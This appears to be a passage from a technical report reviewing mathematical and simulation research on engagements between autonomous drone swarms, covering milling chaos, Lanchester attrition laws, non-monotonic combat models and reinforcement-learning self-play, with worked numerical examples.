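Kamimoto, Hindes and Schwartz (2023), in *The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision*, found that a mill formed by two swarms can be chaotic. In a chaotic system, two slightly different starting positions soon lead to quite different motions. The system is deterministic, but no measurement is precise enough to support a long forecast.

They simulated two swarms of 50 drones with α = 1, β = 5, λ = 0.1, *l* = 0.5 and Δ*y* = 4, and changed only the strength of repulsion, *C*. These swarms mill at a lower λ than those in the earlier example because their repulsion has a shorter range, which leaves a stronger net pull. The settled motion was periodic, or repeating, at *C* = 0.51. At 0.70 it was quasi-periodic, combining rhythms that never exactly realign, and at 0.89 it was chaotic.

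Kamimoto and colleagues tested for chaos with the 0–1 test, which uses the successive values of one coordinate of one drone as the step lengths of an imaginary walker who turns by a fixed angle after each step. If the drone's motion is regular, the walker stays within a limited area and the test gives a value near 0. If the motion is chaotic, the walker drifts away as in a random walk and the value is near 1. The researchers repeated this for 100 randomly chosen angles, took the median and counted 0.9 or more as chaos. The motion was regular until *C* was a little over 0.8, and chaos began at about 0.84.

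They also counted how many basic patterns of movement it takes to reproduce 95 percent of the variation in the drones' positions and velocities. It took 4 for the periodic mill, 6 for the quasi-periodic one and about 140 for the chaotic one. The high count for the chaotic mill is a problem for methods like the two-disc calculation, which replace many drones with a few averages. Kamimoto and colleagues suspect that such averages may not mean much when repulsion is strong.

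The researchers have not seen this change to chaos in a single swarm that follows the same equations. This suggests that two swarms together can be harder to forecast than either alone, even for someone with both sides' code, but it does not prove that a single swarm never becomes chaotic. The 0–1 test also does not measure how quickly a forecast goes wrong, so we don't know whether an analyst could forecast a minute ahead or only a second.

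The chaos makes a particular drone's position in the mill unpredictable over long periods, but the centre of the mill stays in place and the drones remain around it. The degree of mixing is also predictable from *C*. When *C* is between about 0.81 and 0.95, the swarms circle as two recognisable groups, and above that they blend. A commander could still predict whether an incoming swarm would be stopped.

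### Turning the other swarm around

A side that can predict the type of outcome can also try to bring about the type it wants. *Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision* (Hindes, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) works out how a red swarm could reverse a blue swarm flying toward it. The paper uses a different equation, in which each drone has a preferred direction as well as a preferred speed, as it would when flying to a distant target. If a drone departs from this preferred velocity, its controls correct it with a strength set by α. Drones still attract and repel one another, but the strengths can now differ between the two sides.

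If the swarms differ only in their numbers and preferred velocities, and they merge, the combined flock travels at the average preferred velocity of all its members. In one simulation of wheeled robots, 10 red robots heading left at 0.16 metres per second met 20 blue ones heading right at 0.05. The average is (20 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.16)/30, or −0.02 metres per second, where negative means left, so the blue robots reversed direction and the whole group moved slowly left.

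Red can outweigh blue in this average with more robots or faster ones. But if red relies too much on speed, the two swarms separate and blue continues on its way. Red therefore needs a minimum number of robots, which for the 20 blue robots was 7.08 in theory and 7 in simulations.

For large swarms, this minimum number of red robots does not depend on the number of blue robots. To stop the blue swarm, red has to cancel the drive of each blue robot, and every red robot pulls on every blue one. Against a larger blue swarm, red therefore needs faster robots but not more of them. Seven red robots would need a target speed slightly above 0.14 metres per second to reverse 20 blue robots, and slightly above 0.29 to reverse 40. If blue doubles its speed instead, red needs twice as many robots.

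All of this assumes that blue's robots are as attracted to red's as they are to one another, which few enemies would arrange. Hindes and colleagues also studied a more hostile case, in which red chases blue and blue flees. Red can still drive blue off course, but now too many red robots spoil the effect. The pull on each red robot grows with the number of blue ones, and the push on each blue robot grows with the number of red ones. For the chase to hold together,

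*N*_B *a*/α_R > *N*_R *b*/α_B

where *N*_B and *N*_R are the numbers of blue and red robots, *a* is the strength of red's attraction to blue, *b* is the strength of blue's aversion to red, and α_R and α_B set how firmly each side holds to its preferred velocity. In one set of runs *a* was 0.06, *b* was 0.07, α_R was 4 and α_B was 3.3. With those values red can have at most about 0.71 times as many robots as blue, or 14 against 20. A fifteenth would help to push blue out of reach.

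So before red can steer blue, it has to know how many robots blue has, their intended direction and speed, how firmly they hold to that course, and how strongly and at what range they react to other robots. Above all, it has to know whether they approach or avoid red's robots, because reinforcements help in one case and do harm in the other. Red then has to set its own number of robots, velocity and controls to match. This is a precise version of what Scharre calls behavioral hacking, and it gives blue the same reason to keep its rules secret.

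### Learning the other side's rules

Red might learn some of this by watching. *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained at the Naval Postgraduate School to recognise an attacking swarm's tactics from its movements. The attackers either shared out their targets or all went for the nearest one, and they either flew at a target's current position or aimed ahead of it, which made four possible tactics. In simulation, the network identified the correct tactic 97 percent of the time after 20 time steps, and 80 percent of the time with 50 percent noise in the measurements.

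In a follow-up study, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025), the defenders moved in ways meant to make the attackers reveal their characteristics. Flying straight at the attackers was almost always the worst choice, probably because the attackers then hardly had to manoeuvre. After training on many different conditions, the neural network reached 75 to 94 percent accuracy with only two to five defenders.

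These results make secrecy look less secure than Scharre's argument suggests, but the task was easy in important ways. All the attackers used the same tactic and never switched, and the network received their complete paths. It could output only four labels, so it would have given one of them even to a tactic that nobody had thought of. Naming a tactic is also easier than estimating its parameters. According to the 2025 paper, the same group had earlier estimated the coefficients of an adversary's force law, but had assumed that the observer already knew what kind of law it was.

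Peltier and colleagues looked for data from real flights and found about ten usable engagements in a contest between US service academies. Vehicle failures and communication problems made even these of little value for their purpose.

### What the models leave out

An analyst who knows both sides' parameters can thus often predict whether two model swarms will scatter, merge or mill. How well these predictions apply to a fight depends on the models' assumptions. The most important is that, in the milling work, both sides obey the same force law, so each drone is as attracted to enemy drones as to those on its own side. In their 2021 paper, Hindes and colleagues defend the shared force law as a reasonable baseline for simple robots of similar design. Milling depends on this attraction, because the orbit equation gives no orbit at any λ without an inward pull. A designer could therefore prevent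 milling by writing software that ignores enemy drones except to avoid hitting them.

A contest between opponents that follow different rules can still have thresholds, with predictable behavior in one range and chaos in another. *A minimal model of predator-swarm interactions* (Chen and Kolokolnikov, 2014) studies a single predator chasing a swarm that flees from it. For one set of parameter values, the prey escape if the predator's attraction to them is below 0.2190. Between 0.2190 and 0.7557, they form a ring with the predator stuck in the middle. Above 0.7557, the predator chases them around in patterns that can become chaotic, and at still higher values it catches them. An exact formula gives the thresholds at 0.2190 and 0.7557. The model has a single predator rather than a second swarm.

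Schwartz and colleagues report experiments that tested the milling model with real aircraft while keeping the shared force law. In one run, eight palm-sized quadcopters met eight simulated drones. In another, five quadcopters and 45 simulated drones met 50 simulated ones. Mills formed in both. Cameras tracked the quadcopters in a room 15 metres square, and a single ground station combined all the positions and calculated where each quadcopter should go next. The tests show that real aircraft can carry out the motion, but not that two independently developed swarms with separate computers would do the same.

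These models also omit the destruction of drones, which would change the forces between drones as well as their number. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, found that a model can badly overestimate how well a defence works if destroyed drones continue to repel attackers, an error they call "ghost herding". In the milling model, each loss lowers *N* and so raises the threshold, and enough losses might allow two swarms that had been circling each other to separate.

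Finally, the modeled drones keep the same α, β, λ and *C* throughout the encounter, whereas a real swarm's software could detect that it was flying in circles and switch to another rule. An analyst would then have to find out what the new rule was and calculate a new threshold.

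## Attrition models and simulated drone battles

The physicists' drones steer toward and away from each other but never shoot. The simplest attrition models leave out position and track only how fast two forces destroy each other. Agent-based simulations combine movement and attrition, with drones that manoeuvre by rules and can be shot down.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known attrition model in 1916, in a book about aircraft in war. Let *r* and *b* be the numbers of Red and Blue drones still flying. If each Blue drone destroys β Red drones a minute, and each Red drone destroys ρ Blue ones, then

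rate of change of *r* = −β*b*

rate of change of *b* = −ρ*r*

This is the simplest kind of closed loop. When Blue loses a drone, Red loses drones more slowly, so Red has more left to destroy the rest of Blue.

During the battle ρ*r*² and β*b*² shrink at the same rate, 2ρβ*rb*, so their difference stays constant. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per drone multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a bigger force shoots more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

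If 10 drones fight 8 of equal quality, the numbers that flew at Camp Roberts, the difference of the squares is 100 − 64 = 36. The larger side therefore has √36, or 6, drones left when the smaller side has none. To match the larger side, each of the 8 would have to be 100/64, or about 1.56, times as effective as each of the 10. If every drone destroyed one enemy per 30 seconds on average, the battle would last about 33 seconds, leaving a supervisor very little time.

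The law assumes that every drone can fire at any enemy and switches to a new target immediately. If the drones pair off in duels instead, both sides lose drones at the same rate, and 10 drones beat 8 with only 2 left. Lanchester called this the linear law. A dogfight probably falls between the two, since a plane with a fixed weapon can hit only what is in front of it.

Real battles don't fit the square law well. The Dupuy Institute, which studies data on historical combat, found that the relationship between the ratio of forces and the ratio of losses was much the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991, although Lanchester's reasoning about modern weapons implies it should have changed. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes part of the mismatch between simulated battles and the historical record to chance, which the deterministic equations leave out.

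### When losses fall at random

A random version of the law keeps the same logic but removes one unit at a time. In *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, Hankin (2024) considers two fleets of equal quality, with *r* Red ships and *b* Blue ships. The chance that the next ship to sink is Red's is *b*/(*r* + *b*). Each side's chance of losing the next ship is therefore proportional to the size of the enemy fleet, so the smaller side is more likely to lose it.

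When two drones fight one, the pair destroys the single drone and wins with probability 2/3. Otherwise the pair loses a drone, and each side then has an even chance of winning. The pair therefore wins with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

When three drones face two, the next loss leaves three against one with probability 3/5, and the three then win with probability 23/24. Otherwise, the next loss leaves two against two, and each side has an even chance. The side that started with three therefore wins with probability 3/5 × 23/24 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 31/40.

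By the same arithmetic, 10 drones have about a 79 percent chance of beating 8. The square law predicts 6 survivors, but exactly 6 survive in only about 11 percent of battles. The odds can be calculated exactly even though the winner of any one battle can't be predicted. Mathematicians call this the OK Corral problem, after the 1881 gunfight, and *On death processes and urn models* (2011) recounts how they found explicit formulas for the number of survivors.

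Chance matters most when the sides are closely matched. Under the square law, two equal forces wear each other down to nothing. In the random version, one of them always wins because, as *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) explains, fluctuations eventually give one group a decisive advantage. When unequal swarms grow but keep the same ratio, chance matters less. A swarm of 100 drones beats one of 80 in more than 99 percent of battles. Larger swarms therefore make the winner easier to predict in this model, but it leaves out manoeuvres, which larger numbers could complicate.

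The odds are only as accurate as the rule used to calculate them. If the drones fight duels, so that each side is equally likely to suffer the next loss regardless of numbers, the side with 10 drones wins about 69 percent of the time instead of 79. An analyst would need to know which rule was closer to the truth, and could hardly tell from a few real battles.

### Fifty drones against fifty

In *UAV Swarm Tactics*, his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Gaertner (2013) used an agent-based simulation and a purely mathematical model to study a battle in which the drones manoeuvre.

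His simulated battle takes place in a box of air 10 kilometres long, 10 wide and 4 high. Red and Blue have bases at opposite ends, and each starts with 50 identical fixed-wing drones in the air. Each swarm tries to destroy the other's base by crashing into it, while shooting down drones that threaten its own. The battle ends when a base falls or a swarm has no drones left. Communication is perfect, drones on the same side never mistake each other for enemies, and none runs out of fuel or ammunition.

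No central controller directs the drones. Each drone stays near its teammates, avoids hitting them, shares every detection, and chooses its own target. It gives each enemy drone it knows about a score. To calculate the score, it adds an allowance for turning toward the enemy to the distance, then multiplies the total by the sum of a fixed weight and the number of teammates already assigned to that enemy. It then goes for the enemy drone or the base, whichever has the lowest score.

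A higher weight makes a swarm less aggressive. With a weight of 9, an enemy drone 0.7 kilometres straight ahead that no teammate has targeted scores 6.3. A drone 6 kilometres from the enemy's base flies on because the base has a lower score, 6. With a weight near zero, it would turn and fight. A drone can fire once an enemy is in range and almost straight ahead, and it is most likely to destroy its target from above or below, where the target exposes the most surface.

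The two swarms form a closed loop because each drone recalculates its target at every step as the enemy moves. The simulation has no human supervisor, so we can't tell from it whether one could have kept up.

Gaertner varied twelve settings, including the two weights, the maximum number of drones that could attack one enemy at once, the number of hits a base could take and Blue's starting formation. He simulated 1,050 combinations 126 times each, for a total of 132,300 battles. With 126 battles per combination, the estimated odds for each are accurate to within about nine percentage points.

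He then fitted a statistical formula to 90 percent of the battles and tested it on the rest, where it predicted the winner correctly 86 percent of the time. It needed 75 terms because the effect of one setting often depended on another. The formula used both sides' settings as inputs, and a commander would not know both.

Red's weight mattered most. Once it was 5 or more, Blue's chances fell sharply whatever weight Blue chose. The second most important factor was the distance at which Red's drones stopped advancing on a broad front and turned toward Blue's base. Red did best when they turned at roughly the halfway point. Blue did well to attack hard when a single hit would destroy a base. When a base could take eleven hits, Blue did better with a lower weight, perhaps because an all-out attack lost too many drones to destroy the base.

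Starting formation and the tendency to stay together mattered less than Gaertner had expected. In 1,000 further battles with a recommended set of values, Blue started in a tight central group and Red started evenly spread out. Blue won 53.2 percent of these battles, a result barely distinguishable from an even contest.

Two features of the design limit these findings. Red's choices mattered more than Blue's, which is odd because the swarms had identical drones. Gaertner suspects this is because he varied Blue's starting positions but always scattered Red's evenly. Each battle also stopped as soon as one base fell, which made aggressive swarms look much better because the other side had no chance to strike back. When Red attacked recklessly, Blue usually had more drones left and could probably have gone on to destroy Red's base too.

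### Where the mathematical model differs

Gaertner's second method was a Markov process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. It starts with one drone on each side. Each has a 49 percent chance of getting behind the other and a 1 percent chance of reaching the enemy's base first. A drone in pursuit shoots down its target 60 percent of the time, loses it 28 percent of the time and ends up being chased 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 2 percent, one of the drones destroys the enemy base. By the end, each drone has a 47 percent chance of having shot down the other and a 3 percent chance of having destroyed the base.

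The larger battle, which starts at 50 against 50, repeats this result. A base has a 6 percent chance of falling at each step, so the battle lasts about 17 steps on average and one side almost never wipes out the other.

Gaertner reports that the two methods agree, and they do agree on the main point, that attack is favoured. In a version with 10 drones a side, a swarm of inferior drones could win almost half the time by attacking the enemy's base more aggressively. Even without a change of tactics, the inferior side won about 25 percent of the time against a much better one.

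The agreement is weaker support than it seems. Both models end when the first base falls, so both favour whichever side gets there first. Gaertner also chose the Markov model's probabilities himself instead of measuring them in the simulation, and the two models differ in what they can represent:

| | Agent-based simulation | Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits needed to destroy a base | 1 to 11 | 1 |
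| Drones that can attack one enemy | up to 9 | 1 |
| Source of the odds of a kill | weapon setting and angle of attack | assumed values |
| Can show that a tough base favours a less aggressive Blue | yes | no |

Under the Markov model's duel rule, a Blue loss is as likely when 50 Blue drones face 5 as when 50 face 50. The rule leaves out the advantage of numbers that the square law describes. The simulation lets several drones attack one opponent, so the two models could lead a commander to quite different decisions about how to concentrate a force.

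### When more defenders stop helping

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, looked for a simple formula to describe thousands of simulated battles. A red swarm flies at a valuable target, and a blue swarm takes off from the target to intercept it. Drones on each side stay together by attracting and repelling one another. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls with distance. Blue drones head for the centre of the red swarm, while red drones steer away from any blue drone within 6 distance units.

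That last rule mattered in a sample battle of 40 against 40, where the two sides' drones had identical weapons and differed only in how they reacted to the enemy. Red spread out, flew around Blue and drew it into a chase from behind, then destroyed every defender and the target. Clark and colleagues say Red's advantage was hard to predict without watching the battle unfold. Studying either swarm alone would not have revealed it, but running the simulation with both sets of rules could have.

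They varied the numbers of drones, the rates of fire and the weapon ranges, averaging five starts for each combination. The share of red drones that survived depended mainly on how many defenders there were compared with Red's "effective size":

*N*_eff = *A* × *N*_R × (ρ/β)^0.6

Here *N*_R is the number of red drones, and ρ and β now stand for Red's and Blue's rates of fire. *A* depends on weapon range. If *x* is Blue's range divided by Red's, *A* is roughly 5e^(−1.8*x*) when *x* is at least about 0.6.

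The exponent would be 0.5 under Lanchester's square law, so the trade-off between numbers and rate of fire stayed close to the law's even with avoidance, chases and limited range. Doubling Blue's numbers helps more than doubling its rate of fire.

Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between two types of defending drone. Suppose 50 attackers have a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6. The first type of defender has a rate of fire of 2 and a range of 4, and the second matches the attackers on both. The formula gives an effective size of about 50 for the first type and 41 for the second. By their rule, the defender needs about twice the effective size to win, which means roughly 99 drones of the first type or 83 of the second. The second type is the better buy unless each drone costs over 20 percent more.

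Beyond that point, each extra defender helps less. On the curve Clark and colleagues fitted to the results, half the attackers survive when the number of defenders equals the effective size, a fifth survive with twice as many defenders, and about 6 percent survive with four times as many. They count the mission as a failure if even one attacker survives, so their factor of two is only a rough guide.

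Extra drones also do little good if their weapons can't reach the enemy. When Blue's range fell too low, Red's effective size rose at least tenfold and sometimes over a hundredfold, probably because red drones keep their distance and short-ranged defenders rarely get close enough to hit them. The threshold comes from Blue's weapons and Red's avoidance together, since the weapon formula itself has no sudden cut-off.

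In another scenario from the same paper, red drones scatter on fixed courses and Blue hunts them. A standard algorithm used all 10 defenders, but a program that planned their paths in advance needed only 5. Planning ahead worked because the targets did not react to the defenders. The defenders' effective size grew as their number to the power 1.5, whereas Red's effective size in the first scenario grew in direct proportion to its numbers. A scaling rule from one kind of battle may therefore be wrong for another.

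### How reinforcements can lose a battle

An extra drone can hurt the side that receives it, even in a model with no randomness. Both the square law and Clark's formula assume that this never happens.

Suppose Blue has 8 drones in the air and 6 in reserve, all equal in quality to Red's. Blue's software launches the reserve immediately if it counts at least 12 attackers, and otherwise holds it back until the first 8 are gone. If Red attacks with 11 drones, then by the square law it beats the first 8 with about 7.5 left, and the reserve with about 4.6 left. Adding a twelfth drone makes Red lose, because Blue then launches all 14 of its drones at once and wins with about 7 left.

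In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) found this effect across large parts of a simple combat model at RAND, an American research organization. They called a model non-monotonic if adding capability to one side could make that side's result worse. They attributed the effect to decisions to reinforce based on the state of the battle.

Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, sets out their rules. At each time step Blue loses 1/2048 of Red's current strength, and Red loses 1/512 of Blue's, so a Blue soldier is four times as effective. The rest of the model consists of thresholds:

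| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for reinforcements if the Red-to-Blue ratio is | 4 or more | 2.5 or less |
| or if its own strength falls below | 80% of its start | 80% of its start |
| Withdraws if the Red-to-Blue ratio is | 10 or more | 1.5 or less |
| or if its own strength falls below | 70% of its start | 70% of its start |

Each side can call up five blocks of 300 soldiers, and each block takes 70 steps to arrive. A few extra Red soldiers can make Blue call for a block slightly earlier, and the block may then arrive just before Blue would have withdrawn instead of just after. Its arrival changes the force ratio, which changes when Red calls for its own reinforcements, and so on through the later blocks.

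If Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red wins once it starts with about 2,800 or more, as one would expect. If Blue starts with 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's starting strength rises from 700 to 1,800. Dewar and colleagues connected this effect with chaos because tiny changes at the start lead to very different battles. These changes can alter who wins, whereas the type of outcome stayed predictable in the chaotic mills of colliding swarms.

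*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), a later journal version, points out that many modellers claim only to tell which of two options is better, not to forecast a battle. Even that comparison is unreliable in a non-monotonic model, because a better weapon may lose in one run and win in another with ten more soldiers.

### Chaos or bad rules?

Vinyard reviews the critics' years-long argument over what had gone wrong in the RAND model. The mathematician Julian Palmore named three possible causes of such instabilities: computer arithmetic, thresholds where a tiny change sends the program down a different branch, and faulty decision logic.

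The analyst Cooper made the simplest repair in 1994. In the original model, simulated commanders decided whether to withdraw by counting only the troops already fighting, ignoring reserves on the way. When Cooper included the reserves, the reversals disappeared. Huber and Tolk removed most of the reversals by basing decisions on the mission instead of on fixed thresholds. On this view, the reversals came from bad decision rules rather than from any inherent unpredictability in the battle.

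The invented drone battle partly supports the critics. If Blue always launched all 14 drones, adding a twelfth attacker could never hurt Red. But the bad rule is Blue's, and Red's engineers, who are surprised by its effect, can neither see it nor fix it. Cooper could correct both commanders in the RAND model because he could see both sides' rules.

Others proposed adding randomness, so that a threshold would vary a little from run to run. Louer, who had met the same problem in an Army model in 1971, reported that this gave sensible trends. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar produced a case in which it made the problem worse, and Cooper replied that other rules in their model had kept the random thresholds from having any effect. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) concluded that the result depends on where and how much randomness the modeller adds.

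Vinyard tested this on a much larger scale, with about ten billion runs of the RAND model. He first ran it without randomness and found reversals in 78 of 144 maps of the results. They appeared in every map that varied the delay before reinforcements arrived, and in none that varied the withdrawal thresholds. He then made some settings random and averaged 1,000 battles at each point. Randomizing the rates at which soldiers killed each other reduced his measure of the reversals by a factor of about 10,000 on average, but randomizing some other combinations of settings increased it by a factor of about 100.

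So a battle whose winner flips with every small change can still have odds that vary smoothly, provided the randomness represents something real, such as luck in shooting. If a modeller adds randomness only to smooth the graph, it hides the problem. Checking the program carefully does not always rule the problem out either. Vinyard cites a US Army model that produced reversals in 2000 even though its analysts had confirmed that the code and data were correct.

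### Which enemy the odds describe

Simulation can estimate the odds in a battle that nobody has fought, but running more simulated battles reduces only the sampling error. Raising Gaertner's 126 battles per combination to 12,600 would narrow that error from about nine percentage points to less than one. The estimate could still be wrong if the real Red swarm follows different rules from the simulated one.

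Gaertner warns that his Red pursued the same goal as his Blue, which a real enemy might not do. An opponent that only wanted to protect its own base might never make the all-out attack that decided many of his battles. Clark and colleagues say that their exponents are specific to their models and may change with the assumptions. They report the average share of attackers that survive, not how often Blue wins, and leave the spread around that average to later work.

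A commander who simulates many possible enemies has to guess how likely each one is before combining the results. If Blue's victory rate ranged from 20 to 90 percent across plausible opponents, the commander would learn more from that range than from an average of 60 percent.

Experiments with real aircraft can show whether drones turn, sense and communicate as the model assumes. They are less help with attrition if a computer decides the kills. Walton and colleagues point out that using software to remove vehicles according to a set probability repeats the model's assumption about losses instead of testing it. They describe the numbers of defenders in their simulations as trade-offs within the model, not as estimates of the force a real defence would need.

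## Simulated swarms that learn their tactics

Gaertner and the other modellers wrote the rules their simulated drones followed. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the rules by trial and error. The designer chooses a reward, such as a point for each enemy drone destroyed, and an opponent to practise against. The program then plays a huge number of simulated encounters and adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing each action, to collect more reward.

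The finished policy is usually a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers. An engineer can learn very little from reading those numbers, so the practical way to find out how the swarm behaves is to run it. Its behavior depends on both the reward and the practice opponent, and a real enemy may fight differently than the practice one.

### Early methods with a fixed enemy

The first methods for steering one large swarm against another gave the enemy a fixed plan. *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem* (Uzun and Üre, 2020) used no learning. It divided the map into cells, and a red swarm crossed the map toward a base, each drone picking its next cell at random from a fixed table of probabilities. The blue swarm had access to the table and Red's positions. It chose a line of cells in front of the base, calculated what share of Red would reach each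 one, and spread its own drones along the line in the same proportions. Opposing drones that met in a cell destroyed each other one for one.

Any mismatch between how the two swarms are distributed lets attackers through. Suppose 1,000 red drones attack three cells, split 50, 30 and 20 percent, and 1,000 blue drones defend them, split 40, 40 and 20 percent. In the first cell, 500 red drones meet 400 blue ones, so 100 get past. On a grid of 64 cells with 1,000 drones a side, Uzun and Üre predicted that 78 red drones would get past, and 69 did. When Blue recalculated after each round of losses, only 13 got past. With 200 drones a side in three dimensions, they predicted 13 but 21 got past, because the red drones' random choices strayed from the expected shares. Recalculating cut that to 7.

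These forecasts were possible because Blue had Red's program and Red never reacted. Apart from drone losses, influence ran only from Red to Blue, so the two swarms did not form a closed loop. Uzun and Üre left evasive enemies for future work.

Demir and Ure (2022), in *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*, used reinforcement learning so that Blue would not need to know the enemy's plan. Their policy receives each swarm summarized as three clusters, so the problem does not grow with the number of drones. Once a second, it divides Blue's drones into up to five groups and sets an average command for each group and how far individual drones may depart from it. Training took 800,000 steps, or six hours on a laptop, and started with an easy scenario before adding harder ones. Blue destroyed every enemy drone in the three main scenarios, one with 100 drones against 50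 and two with 50 against 50.

The two equal battles differed only in the reward, so they show how much it matters. In both, the enemy came in two waves. Rewarded for destroying enemies quickly, the swarm split into three groups. One fought the first wave while the other two raced ahead to attack the second. When Demir and Ure added a bonus for outnumbering each enemy drone, the swarm stayed together, overwhelmed the first wave and then turned to the second.

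The enemy flew set attack patterns in all of these battles. Demir and Ure wrote that the method still needed testing against an enemy that "acts intelligently", and suggested making policies compete with each other, as in the Go program AlphaGo.

### Training two sides against each other

In the simplest form of such competition, called self-play, each side trains against the latest version of the other, and the two take turns improving. This makes the training itself a closed loop, in which the two sides can keep cycling through the same tactics.

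Suppose there are only three tactics, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Red starts with B. Blue learns A, Red replies with C, Blue with B, Red with A and Blue with C. Red's best reply is then B, the tactic it started with. Each new version beat the one it trained against, but neither side ended up any better.

A better measure of progress is *exploitability*, which is how much an opponent who knows a policy can gain by choosing the best reply to it. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, a swarm that always uses A has an exploitability of 1, because an enemy that uses C always wins. If the swarm uses A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent, the enemy's best reply is still C, which wins 50 percent of encounters and loses 30 percent, for an exploitability of 0.2. If the swarm uses each tactic a third of the time, at random, its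 exploitability is zero. Its average result is then zero against any enemy, even though nobody can predict its next move.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that cycles like this make win rates hard to interpret. Their policy controls a team of three simulated drones that plays volleyball against another three. It won 82.9 percent of games on average against five rival policies, including 71 percent against a hand-written one. Because this average depends on which rivals are included, they also compared policies using a method that weights ten randomly chosen opponents according to a game-theoretic equilibrium.

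Designers can reduce cycling by keeping old versions of the opponent and training against all of them. No single tactic would work for a program that had to face A, B and C in turn. Designers can also let each side's policy depend on how the whole enemy force is distributed. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, tested this on a rock-paper-scissors game between two populations that they could solve exactly. Perfect play would give Blue −0.333 from the chosen starting position, and their learners averaged −0.331. A rival method never settled, which the researchers attributed to its accounting for its own team's policy but not the opponent's.

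### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Policies trained in competition react to a live opponent. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, a 2025 paper on drone racing, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against a competitor but only 8.7 after the competitor crashed. It also learned to block its rival's path.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on unfamiliar opponents. Three pursuers with nets chase one evader in a realistic flight simulator, and both sides learn. The contest is very small, with a swarm on one side at most, but Gavin and Bronz ran 10,000 encounters for every pairing of pursuers and evader.

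They trained some pursuers against a scripted evader, some against only the latest version of a learning evader, and some against a pool of past evaders. In the pool method, half the encounters were against the latest opponent and half were against older ones, with the hardest appearing most often. They trained evaders in the same three ways. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which the pursuers caught the evader within ten seconds without a crash.

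| Pursuers' training | Against the scripted evader | Against the evader trained on the latest pursuers | Against the evader trained on a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Latest evader only | 69.3 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Pool of past evaders | 88.1 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

Pursuers that had trained only against the scripted evader caught it 65.2 percent of the time, but caught the toughest evader only 3.5 percent of the time. In 84 percent of encounters with the toughest evader, they failed because a pursuer crashed, for example by hitting a teammate or leaving the arena, rather than because the evader escaped. The drop was partly due to the evader's skill, since it was harder to catch for all pursuers except those trained against a pool of evaders. Those pursuers caught each of the study's five kinds of evader between 77 and 93 percent of the time, including kinds they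 had never met.

One pairing resembles a first meeting between two real swarms. Gavin and Bronz matched pursuers trained against a scripted evader with an evader trained against scripted pursuers, so neither side had met anything like the other. Someone relying on the pursuers' own tests would have predicted a catch 65 percent of the time, and someone relying on the evader's would have predicted 2 percent. The actual figure was 44 percent. Someone with both programs could have found it to within about one percentage point by simulating 10,000 encounters. The contest was also too fast for a supervisor. When both sides had trained on a pool of opponents, an encounter took 3.7 seconds on average, counting each failure to catch as ten seconds.

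At a larger scale, Jeloka and colleagues trained two teams of 100 agents on a grid. Blue tries to reach certain target cells and Red tries to stop it. The more an agent's team is outnumbered in its cell, the more likely the agent is to be knocked out. All the agents on a team share one policy, which uses the agent's own position and the distribution of both teams. Scores are based on the share of Blue that reaches the targets, not on win rates. Blue scored 76 against the Red it trained with and 83 to 86 against four Reds trained by other methods. It probably did better against those four because they were weaker, since the Red it trained with was also the hardest opponent for every other Blue that scored at all.

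They also proved a limit on how much an enemy can exploit a team that uses the best policy all its members can share. The limit holds even if the enemy's members all act differently. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the smaller team, so making both teams four times as large halves it. The proof assumes that the team has found the exact best policy, which training only approximates, and that a small change in either team's distribution has only a small effect on what happens next. Battles with sharp thresholds may not meet the second condition.

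*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) reports much less success with a harder task. In a simulation on one consumer graphics card, 25 blue drones had to reach a target defended by three fixed air-defence sites and three mobile interceptors. The blue drones and the interceptors both learned through self-play, in which each side kept a growing set of policies, calculated the best mixture of them and trained a new policy against the enemy's mixture. The trained blue swarm almost never completed the mission, while a simple hand-written controller always did. Self-play was probably not the main cause, because the swarm had also been trained to follow changing priorities set by a commander, and a version with that feature but no self-play failed almost as completely.

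Jiang then measured how exploitable a blue policy was by freezing it and training a new red opponent only to beat it. The self-play policy was no harder to beat than one trained against a scripted enemy, within the margin of error. In an earlier test, self-play had looked about ten times better, but both policies had learned to stay away from the target. The advantage disappeared once Jiang corrected the reward.

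None of these studies combines large swarms, realistic flight and learning on both sides. Some 2026 work on air combat still uses scripted enemies. In one setup in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), two fighter jets face two others, but only one of the four uses a learned policy.

### When learning is chaotic

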